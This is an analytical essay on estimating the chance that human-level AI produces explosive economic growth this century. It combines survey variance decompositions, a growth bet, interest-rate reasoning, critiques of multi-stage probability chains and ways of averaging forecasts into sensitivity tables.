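*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work. The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the lowest estimate by assuming that AI will affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will profitably automate 23 percent of those within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks.

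Cunningham concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by splitting up the variance in their respondents' forecasts, and reached the opposite conclusion. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a normal distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the forecast without a scenario and once for the rapid scenario.
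2. Use the person's probability for the rapid scenario to calculate what they must expect in the other two scenarios combined. For example, if someone expects 2.5 percent growth overall and 3.5 percent in a rapid scenario with a 14 percent chance, they must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86, or about 2.3 percent, otherwise.
3. Pool the distributions and divide the total variance into four parts.

For the economists' growth forecasts, the shares are:

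| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for more than 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI progress.

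This result depends heavily on how little the average economist thinks AI matters. In the calculation, disagreement about AI contributes

(difference in expected growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the scenario probabilities)

The published shares for 2030 imply that the difference in expected growth is about 1 percentage point and that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Disagreement about AI therefore contributes 1² × 0.08², or 0.0064, to a total variance of 2.23. If economists expected the rapid scenario to add 10 points to growth, the same disagreement about AI would contribute 100 times as much variance, more than the present disagreement about growth. So the finding partly reflects the economists' shared belief that even very capable AI would change growth only slightly.

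Karger and colleagues give a made-up example in which the method supports Cunningham's view. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens. Another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Disagreement about AI then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, compared with 3.1 percent for disagreement about growth within a scenario.

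The calculation also doesn't fully separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of those is likelier can appear to disagree about economics. About two thirds of the measured disagreement about growth comes from this combined scenario. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030, so in the 2050 forecasts, two people who agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2050 can appear to disagree about economics. To limit the influence of outliers, the researchers capped growth at 10 percent when pooling the forecasts, which hides some of the disagreement about extreme growth.

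These problems probably don't reverse the conclusion for this sample. Disagreement within the rapid scenario alone contributes 5.6 percent of the variance for 2030, compared with 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario will happen. Cunningham could still be right about published forecasts, because modelers choose very different assumptions about AI, and few people who expect 30 percent growth seem to have taken part in the survey. His list also mixes predictions with results that depend on an assumption. The 30-point estimate comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next decade.

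The survey suggests that many economists would still expect growth below 5 percent even if they were convinced that human-level AI was coming. A forecast to 2100 should therefore not assume that, once convinced, they would assign a high probability to the growth link.

### Why debate has changed so few minds

Participants in the tournament had months to persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. According to Asterisk, the superforecasters' median on the growth question fell from 5 to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold.

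The Institute then ran a more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing beliefs about AI spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying one another's arguments. They had to summarise the opposing case well enough to satisfy its supporters. Their forecasts still didn't converge. Asterisk gives no growth forecasts from the exercise, which is therefore only indirect evidence about the growth link.

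The Asterisk essay blames weak arguments. Its author is almost certainly the economist Matt Clancy, because the essayist took part as a sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth, and the contents page of issue 03 names only Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who argued the other side.

On this account, people begin with different probabilities because of a lifetime of experience, most of it unrelated to AI, and no argument so far has been strong enough to overcome that difference. The standard rule for learning from evidence shows why:

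new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it weren't. Evidence with a strength of 2 would move a sceptic from 3 percent to about 6 percent and a believer from 25 percent to 40 percent, widening the gap between them from 22 to about 34 percentage points. Moving the sceptic to 25 percent would take evidence with a strength of about 11.

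Economic models rarely provide evidence that strong. The essay's example is Jones and Tonetti's automation model, which produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. A reader who already found one set of assumptions more believable has little reason to switch.

The essayist admits that the argument is close to a tautology if a weak argument means one that changes nobody's mind. The argument also doesn't explain why the superforecasters halved their probability. Something in the tournament moved them, either an argument or learning that other superforecasters were even more sceptical. Still, the essay is probably right that people need new observations more than new arguments. Until they have them, there is little reason to trust a forecast more because it survived months of debate.

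### A bet on growth by 2033

Bets give people a reason to be honest about their probabilities. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Rebounds from a recession don't count, and only humans count as people.

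At these odds, a dollar bet on rapid growth wins four dollars, so the bet has a positive expected profit if the probability of rapid growth is above 20 percent. The document calls 20 percent the implied probability, but if both sides are betting to make money, MacAskill's side thinks the probability is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Moll and Imas's article suggests that Moll's probability is much lower.

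Someone who takes MacAskill's side of the bet expecting to profit must think the growth link is fairly high. If human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving early enough, and other causes of rapid growth were negligible, the growth link for this 15 percent threshold would have to be above 40 percent. But the bettors were five volunteers, not a market, and they may have accepted some expected loss in exchange for publicity.

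The bet also covers only one country. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and grew by 15 percent while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, world growth would be only 6 percent. A win for Moll would also be limited evidence about 2100, because human-level AI could arrive after 2033 or take longer to affect growth.

### What interest rates can rule out

Bond prices reflect far more money than a private bet. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher interest if they expect explosive growth. Economists often write this as

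r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, steady growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

Interest rates after inflation on long-term American government bonds have been in the low single digits in recent years. Investors therefore don't seem confident that growth will explode soon. Yet a modest chance of an explosion would be hard to detect. Suppose that investors might be fourteen times as rich as otherwise when a 30-year bond matures, the result of about ten years of 30 percent growth. If γ is 1, each dollar from the bond would then be worth a fourteenth as much to them. The effect on the yield depends on the probability they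 give to this outcome:

| Probability of becoming fourteen times as rich | Rise in the bond's annual yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |
| 100% | 8.8 points |

Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a rise of 0.7 points. The calculation also assumes that bondholders would share in the new wealth, but people who feared losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push interest rates down. Today's rates are therefore good evidence against near-certainty of an explosion within 30 years, but weak evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance. A 30-year bond bought now matures in 2056, so its price is almost no evidence about growth in the rest of the century.

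## Combining the links and testing the result

Economists, AI researchers and superforecasters disagree widely about both links, so any forecast that combines them needs testing. The easiest test is to start from one set of inputs and change them one at a time. Davidson's 2021 inputs, from the appendix on Coefficient Giving's website, make a convenient starting point. They are 45 percent for the arrival link (p), 60 percent for the growth link (q) and 2 percent for explosive growth without timely AI (r):

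total = p × q + (1 − p) × r = 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 28 percent

### Changing one input at a time

| Input changed | New value | Where the value comes from | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival link | 15% | Davidson's prior from the history of failure | 11% |
| Arrival link | 70% | Cotra's best guess in 2020 | 43% |
| Arrival link | 90% | Cotra's high estimate in 2020 | 54% |
| Arrival link | 100% | Certainty | 60% |
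| Growth link | 5% | A strong sceptic about growth | 3% |
| Growth link | 33% | Roughly Davidson's minimum | 16% |
| Growth link | 75% | Davidson's judgement without splitting the link into steps | 35% |
| No-AI branch | 10% | The most that Davidson considers reasonable | 33% |

An input's slope is the number of points the total moves when that input rises by one point. Raising p by one point moves one case in a hundred from the group where the AI doesn't arrive in time, and growth explodes with probability r, to the group where it does, and growth explodes with probability q. The slope of p is therefore q − r. The slope of q is p, because q matters only if the AI arrives in time, and the slope of r is 1 − p, because r matters only if it doesn't.

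| Input | Slope | Slope at the starting values | Effect of 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival link, p | q − r | 0.58 | 5.8 points |
| Growth link, q | p | 0.45 | 4.5 points |
| No-AI branch, r | 1 − p | 0.55 | 5.5 points |

An input matters a lot only if it has a steep slope and a wide plausible range. The slope for r looks steep, but a 10-point increase would make r six times its starting value, and few people would raise it that far.

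As p rises, the slope for q approaches 1 and the slope for r approaches zero. With an arrival link of 90 percent, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the total depends almost entirely on the growth link. Faster progress in AI therefore makes arguments about economics more important to the forecast. The arrival link matters little to someone who gives the growth link only 5 percent. Their slope for p is 0.03, so becoming certain that human-level AI will arrive in time would only raise their total from 3.4 to 5 percent.

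The slopes also show how much the links would have to change to reach the 15 or 60 percent that Davidson could imagine giving on another day. Lowering the growth link to 31 percent would give 15. Raising the growth link alone could not give 60, because with the arrival link at 45 percent, even a growth link of 100 percent gives a total of only 46. He would have to raise both links, for example to about 75 and 80 percent, unless he became certain that the AI would arrive in time.

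Raising p from 45 to 70 percent adds 14.5 percentage points to the result, and raising q from 60 to 75 percent adds 6.75. Raising both adds 25 points, more than the sum of the separate effects, because the higher q also applies to the extra cases in which AI arrives.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose that explosive growth requires five conditions, each with a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or 3 percent. But the conditions may share a cause. AI might turn out to be extremely good at solving problems of every kind, for example, and so help with all five. Suppose that this happens in half of cases and makes each condition 90 percent likely, while in the other half each is only 10 percent likely. Each condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

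0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 30 percent

Using 50 percent for every condition would be a mistake, because each success is evidence about the shared cause. The first condition has a 50 percent chance. If it succeeds, the second has an 82 percent chance. If each earlier condition has succeeded, the third has an 89 percent chance and the last two have about 90 percent each. Multiplying these five probabilities also gives 30 percent.

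Among Moll and Imas's five assumptions for double-digit growth, the first makes the last more likely. If AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, it will probably also automate a good deal of research.

Obstacles to explosive growth can share a cause. Erdil and Besiroglu think the most plausible shared cause is how much large numbers of intelligent machines could achieve by working in parallel for a long time. If they could achieve less than the models predict, several obstacles get worse together. Investors have less reason to pay for automation, governments give up less by regulating AI, and developers feel less urgency about making it reliable.

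The numerical scale behind their verbal ratings shows how much this could matter. "Unlikely", their rating for five of the nine objections, means 10 to 33 percent, and "very unlikely", their rating for the other four, means 1 to 10 percent. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked growth would be between 9 and 57 percent:

- All at the top of their ranges: 0.67^5 × 0.90^4 = 9 percent
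- All at the bottom: 0.90^5 × 0.99^4 = 57 percent

If the objections overlapped completely, the chance would be 67 to 90 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's own rating for explosive growth given human-level AI is "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66 percent on the same scale. That is consistent with moderate overlap, but the ratings are too broad to estimate how much the objections overlap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

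In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky objects to this style of forecasting. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a 50 percent chance. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's estimates implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

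Yudkowsky identifies three errors:

1. Forecasters use the chance of each stage as it looks today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has succeeded. Even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.
2. They leave out other routes to the same result, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
3. They avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. Anyone who lists enough stages can then make almost any event look improbable.

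A small calculation shows how strong the third effect is. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and a forecaster splits it into ten equally likely steps. Each step should get 98.95 percent. If the forecaster cautiously says 95 percent, the product is 60 percent, and at 90 percent a step it is 35 percent. Few people could tell 95 percent from 99 by introspection, yet that difference changes the product by about 30 percentage points.

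Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted more examples of people using the method, and evidence of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Another reader partly defended Yudkowsky. By Kaufman's numbers, a frozen body had about a 3 percent chance of surviving until revival was possible. If it did survive, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. It is nearly impossible to adjust about 30 probabilities for every possibility of this kind.

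*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with about 75 percent confidence, that multiplying conditional probabilities systematically gives answers that are too low. The claim is about how people use the method, since multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, provide a good test case. They entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave human-level AI by 2043 a chance of roughly 10 to 45 percent. Their event is demanding. By 2043, AI has to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, and developers have to have deployed it on a large scale. They split this into ten steps, then repeated the exercise for 2100:

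| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 95% |
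| War does not | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny that their framework is a trick. They say that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to the same AI, and that their probabilities are properly conditional. In a world close to human-level AI, for instance, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but also more regulation and a greater risk of war. They cite their 41 percent estimate for 2100 as evidence that the method can produce a high number.

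The defence only partly works. The 2100 chain shows that multiplying nine probabilities doesn't have to give a tiny total. But its probabilities average about 90 percent, and they would have to average almost 99 percent to give a total of 90 percent. If the forecasters avoided such high numbers, both totals are too low.

When steps are closely correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the estimate for the least likely one and setting the others to 100 percent. Doing this for the five kinds of derailment raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38 to 70 percent, but raises the overall probability for 2043 only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent. So dependence among the derailments isn't the main reason the overall estimate is low.

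The hardware step matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the 10^15 that Cotra used. Setting the two software steps at 90 percent each, which is easier to defend after three more years of AI progress, raises the final probability to 1.3 percent. Also setting the running-cost step at 90 percent raises it to 7.6 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much computing power human-level AI needs, and forecasting without a chain of conditional estimates wouldn't resolve it.

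Davidson's tree is less exposed to the fallacy because its main path multiplies only three numbers: 45, 80 and 75 percent. The gap between his 60 and 75 percent estimates for the growth link may still show a trace of it.

The opposite error is also possible. Someone who listed ten independent ways for growth to explode without AI, and gave each a seemingly small probability of 2 percent, would get 18 percent for r.

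### Averaging forecasters who disagree

Imagine two forecasters whom we trust equally. The optimist puts both links at 90 percent. The sceptic puts the arrival link at 20 percent and the growth link at 10. If we ignore explosive growth without AI, their totals are 81 and 2 percent. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

- Average the totals: (81 + 2) / 2 = 41.5 percent
- Average each link, then multiply: 55 percent × 50 percent = 27.5 percent

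Averaging the two forecasters' final probabilities is right if one of them is correct about every link and we don't know which. Each forecaster's estimates then belong together. Perhaps the optimist believes that intelligence can overcome almost any obstacle, which would make AI both easier to build and more useful once built.

Multiplying the averages is right if being correct about AI makes someone no more or less likely to be correct about economics. There are then four equally likely combinations of links, including the optimist's arrival link with the sceptic's growth link. Their products are 81, 9, 18 and 2 percent, which average 27.5 percent.

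In general,

average of p × q = (average p × average q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance measures how much the two links rise and fall together. Here it is 14 points, which is the whole difference between the two answers. It can also be negative, because forecasters who have a very demanding kind of AI in mind tend to give the arrival link a low probability and the growth link a high one. Averaging the links separately would then make the total too high. Having everyone forecast the same kind of AI fixes this.

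If we treat the views as packages, we also can't use 50 percent as our own growth link. The arrival of human-level AI would be evidence that the optimist was right, since the optimist thought it four and a half times as likely as the sceptic did. Our trust would shift from even to about 82 percent for the optimist, and the growth link would be

0.82 × 90 + 0.18 × 10 = 75 percent

Multiplying this by the 55 percent average for arrival gives 41.5 percent again. An average of growth links should therefore give more weight to people who expected the AI to arrive, if their views on the two links are correlated.

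### Two ways to average probabilities

So far, "average" has meant the arithmetic mean, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. This method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability to odds by dividing it by one minus itself.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts.
3. Convert the result back by dividing it by one plus itself.

Forecasts of 0.1 and 50 percent correspond to odds of 0.001 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is about 0.032, which is a probability of 3 percent, while the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts is 25 percent. For the optimist's 81 percent and the sceptic's 2 percent, the geometric mean of the odds gives 23 percent. The same two people's estimates can therefore produce a forecast of 23, 27.5 or 41.5 percent, depending on the method used to combine them.

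*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, partly because the probabilities of exclusive outcomes have to add up. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Pooling by odds gives every event 32.5 percent, for a total of only 97.5 percent. Separately pooling forecasts of explosive, steady and slowing growth would create the same problem. Rescaling the results to 100 percent would fix the total, but the pooled chance of an event would then depend on which other events people had been asked about.

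The essay also argues that the arithmetic mean is correct when one model is roughly right and nobody knows which, and that it limits the effect of unreliable sources. When two forecasts are averaged, one careless forecast of one in a billion can pull the geometric mean close to zero, but the arithmetic mean will still be at least half the other forecast.

But high outliers cause the opposite problem. A reply to the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is one in a hundred, which would make the ticket look well worth buying.

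The best argument for pooling odds is that it tends to work on questions with known answers. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean on 69 geopolitical questions, and another reply to the essay reports the same pattern for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. A simulation described in the replies suggests why. Each simulated expert sees the evidence at a random time before the event. Those who look later know more and usually give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better.

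This probably doesn't apply to explosive growth. On a question that resolves next month, a forecast of 0.1 percent often means that somebody has good information. Nobody has inside information about 2100, and a very low forecast may simply reflect confidence in one economic model. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better default, as long as a few enthusiasts don't dominate the sample. The choice also matters for real groups. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts for growth above 15 percent were 2.75 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. The arithmetic mean of these is 14 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent.

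Both rules are wrong when forecasters have independent evidence. If two experts start at 50 percent and each finds separate evidence that lowers their forecast to 25 percent, the combined forecast should be 10 percent, but both rules give 25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use similar reasoning to suggest that ten agreeing essays should lower a 20 percent forecast to 10 or even 7 percent. Making this adjustment for explosive growth would be a mistake, because most forecasters rely on the same few growth models and the same estimates of when AI will arrive.

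### Changing the event or the model

Changing p from 45 to 70 percent changes an input. Changing the structure means redefining the event or revising the list of ways it could happen, which can make the old inputs useless.

Threshold and duration are the clearest examples. A single year of 30 percent growth raises output as much as 13 years at 2 percent, and ten such years raise it as much as about 130. Ten years at 20 percent would compress about 90 years of progress into a decade, as one participant noted in the debate that Asterisk published. A growth link estimated for one of these events can't be used for another. Replacing a single deadline with a sum over arrival dates also changes the structure.

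How finely an author divides each outcome into branches can bias a forecast before anyone assigns a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and 2 with it, and observe that counting them equally would suggest a 9 percent chance of transformative AGI by then. They concede that a list of 2 futures without it and 20 with it would suggest 91 percent.

Omitted branches need more care, because they enter the formula in different places. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe ends economic growth for the rest of the century. That rules out every route to explosive growth, so it multiplies the whole total:

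0.95 × 28.1 = 26.7 percent

Now suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that governments or developers deliberately delay an AI that would otherwise have arrived in time. This lowers only the arrival link, from 45 to 40.5 percent, and growth could still explode for other reasons:

0.405 × 0.60 + 0.595 × 0.02 = 25.5 percent

The five kinds of derailment in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2100 chain have a combined chance of about 28 percent. Applying that reduction to Davidson's arrival link would lower his total from 28 to 21 percent. Forecasters whose arrival link already allows for wars and regulation would count those risks twice if they applied it.

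Davidson's tree also mostly omits AI that automates only part of the economy, and how much this branch matters depends on the economic model. Davidson and colleagues calculated that automating 13 percent of tasks could be enough for explosive growth. If so, growth might explode without human-level AI, and r could be far above 2 percent. An r of 20 percent would raise the 2021 total to 38 percent. But their calculation assumes that people can substitute automated work for human work fairly easily (σ is 1), which rules out bottlenecks in the remaining tasks. With bottlenecks, the extra growth would fade as AI workers became plentiful. In Epoch AI's simulation with three added obstacles, growth becomes explosive only at around full automation, which would leave r low.

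Structural differences like these explain why published forecasts can be so far apart. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, and the gap comes from three assumptions. Averaging such forecasts would produce a growth rate that none of the forecasters expects. It is more useful to find the assumptions they disagree about and give a probability to each version.

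### A checklist for building the estimate

1. Define the event so that someone could check it in 2100. Specify the growth rate, how long it has to last, whether it is per person and whether rebounds count.
2. Choose one definition of human-level AI and use it for both links.
3. For each period of the century, estimate the chance that the AI arrives and the chance that growth then has time to build up.
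4. Estimate the growth link by imagining that the AI has already arrived. Ask what must have happened to regulation, robotics and computing costs to make that possible.
5. Assign each doubt to one place in the formula. If robots are already part of the arrival link, leave their invention out of the growth link.
6. Add the other routes, including partial automation, and allow for catastrophe.
7. Use no more steps than the argument needs. Then judge the whole link directly, and look for the reason if the two answers differ.
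8. Where several steps share a cause, estimate them once with the cause present and once with it absent.
9. Change each input across its plausible range, then change the definition, the deadline and the economic model.

### The result with present inputs

The evidence reviewed so far supports an arrival link of 45 to 75 percent for AI that can do both cognitive and physical work by 2080. The growth link is 40 to 70 percent for a single year of explosive growth. For r, Davidson's 2 percent is a reasonable starting value and his 10 percent a reasonable maximum. The midpoints for the two links, with r at 2 percent, give

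0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 34 percent

The arrival range already allows for disasters and deliberate delays, so the calculation does not deduct for them again. Each row of the table changes one input, except for the last two rows.

| Change | Inputs (p, q, r) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 55%, 2% | 34% |
| Low arrival link | 45%, 55%, 2% | 26% |
| High arrival link | 75%, 55%, 2% | 42% |
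| Low growth link | 60%, 40%, 2% | 25% |
| High growth link | 60%, 70%, 2% | 43% |
| High no-AI branch | 60%, 55%, 10% | 37% |
| Ramp-up of 5 years instead of 20 | 68%, 55%, 2% | 38% |
| Ramp-up of 26 years | 56%, 55%, 2% | 32% |
| Ramp-up of 70 years, as with electrification | Under 20%, 55%, 2% | Under 13% |
| More than ten explosive years, per person | 60%, 45%, 2% | 28% |
| Everything low | 45%, 40%, 2% | 19% |
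| Everything high | 75%, 70%, 10% | 55% |

The rows for 5 and 26 years of ramp-up borrow the shifts in arrival probability from the 2026 expert panel, so they are approximate.

Under the strict ten-year definition, the result is 28 percent. This matches Davidson's 2021 result partly by coincidence, since the arrival link has risen from 45 to 60 percent because of rapid AI progress, while the growth link has fallen from 60 to 45 percent, mostly because of doubts about weak links and regulation. If the arrival link stays at 60 percent and the growth link varies across its range under the strict definition, from 30 to 60 percent, the total ranges from 19 to 37 percent.

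Mixing definitions of AI would inflate the result. The probability range for the arrival of a virtual worker, which need not come with capable robots, is 60 to 85 percent. Multiplying the midpoint of that range by a growth link for AI that can also do physical work would raise the single-year total from 34 to 40 percent without any new evidence.

The extreme totals of 19 and 55 percent are less likely than the separate input ranges might suggest, because they require every input to be at the same end of its range. If the two links vary independently and evenly across their ranges, the total has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If they rise and fall together, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The average total is nearly the same in both cases, because the covariance is under one point when the ranges are this narrow.

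Giving weight to people outside these ranges has a larger effect. Many economists expect only slightly faster growth even after very rapid progress in AI. If their view amounts to a growth link of 10 percent, which is a guess because the surveys did not include this question, their total would be 7 percent with the same arrival link. A forecaster who gave this view a quarter of the weight would arrive at 27 percent, and one who gave it half the weight would arrive at 20 percent.
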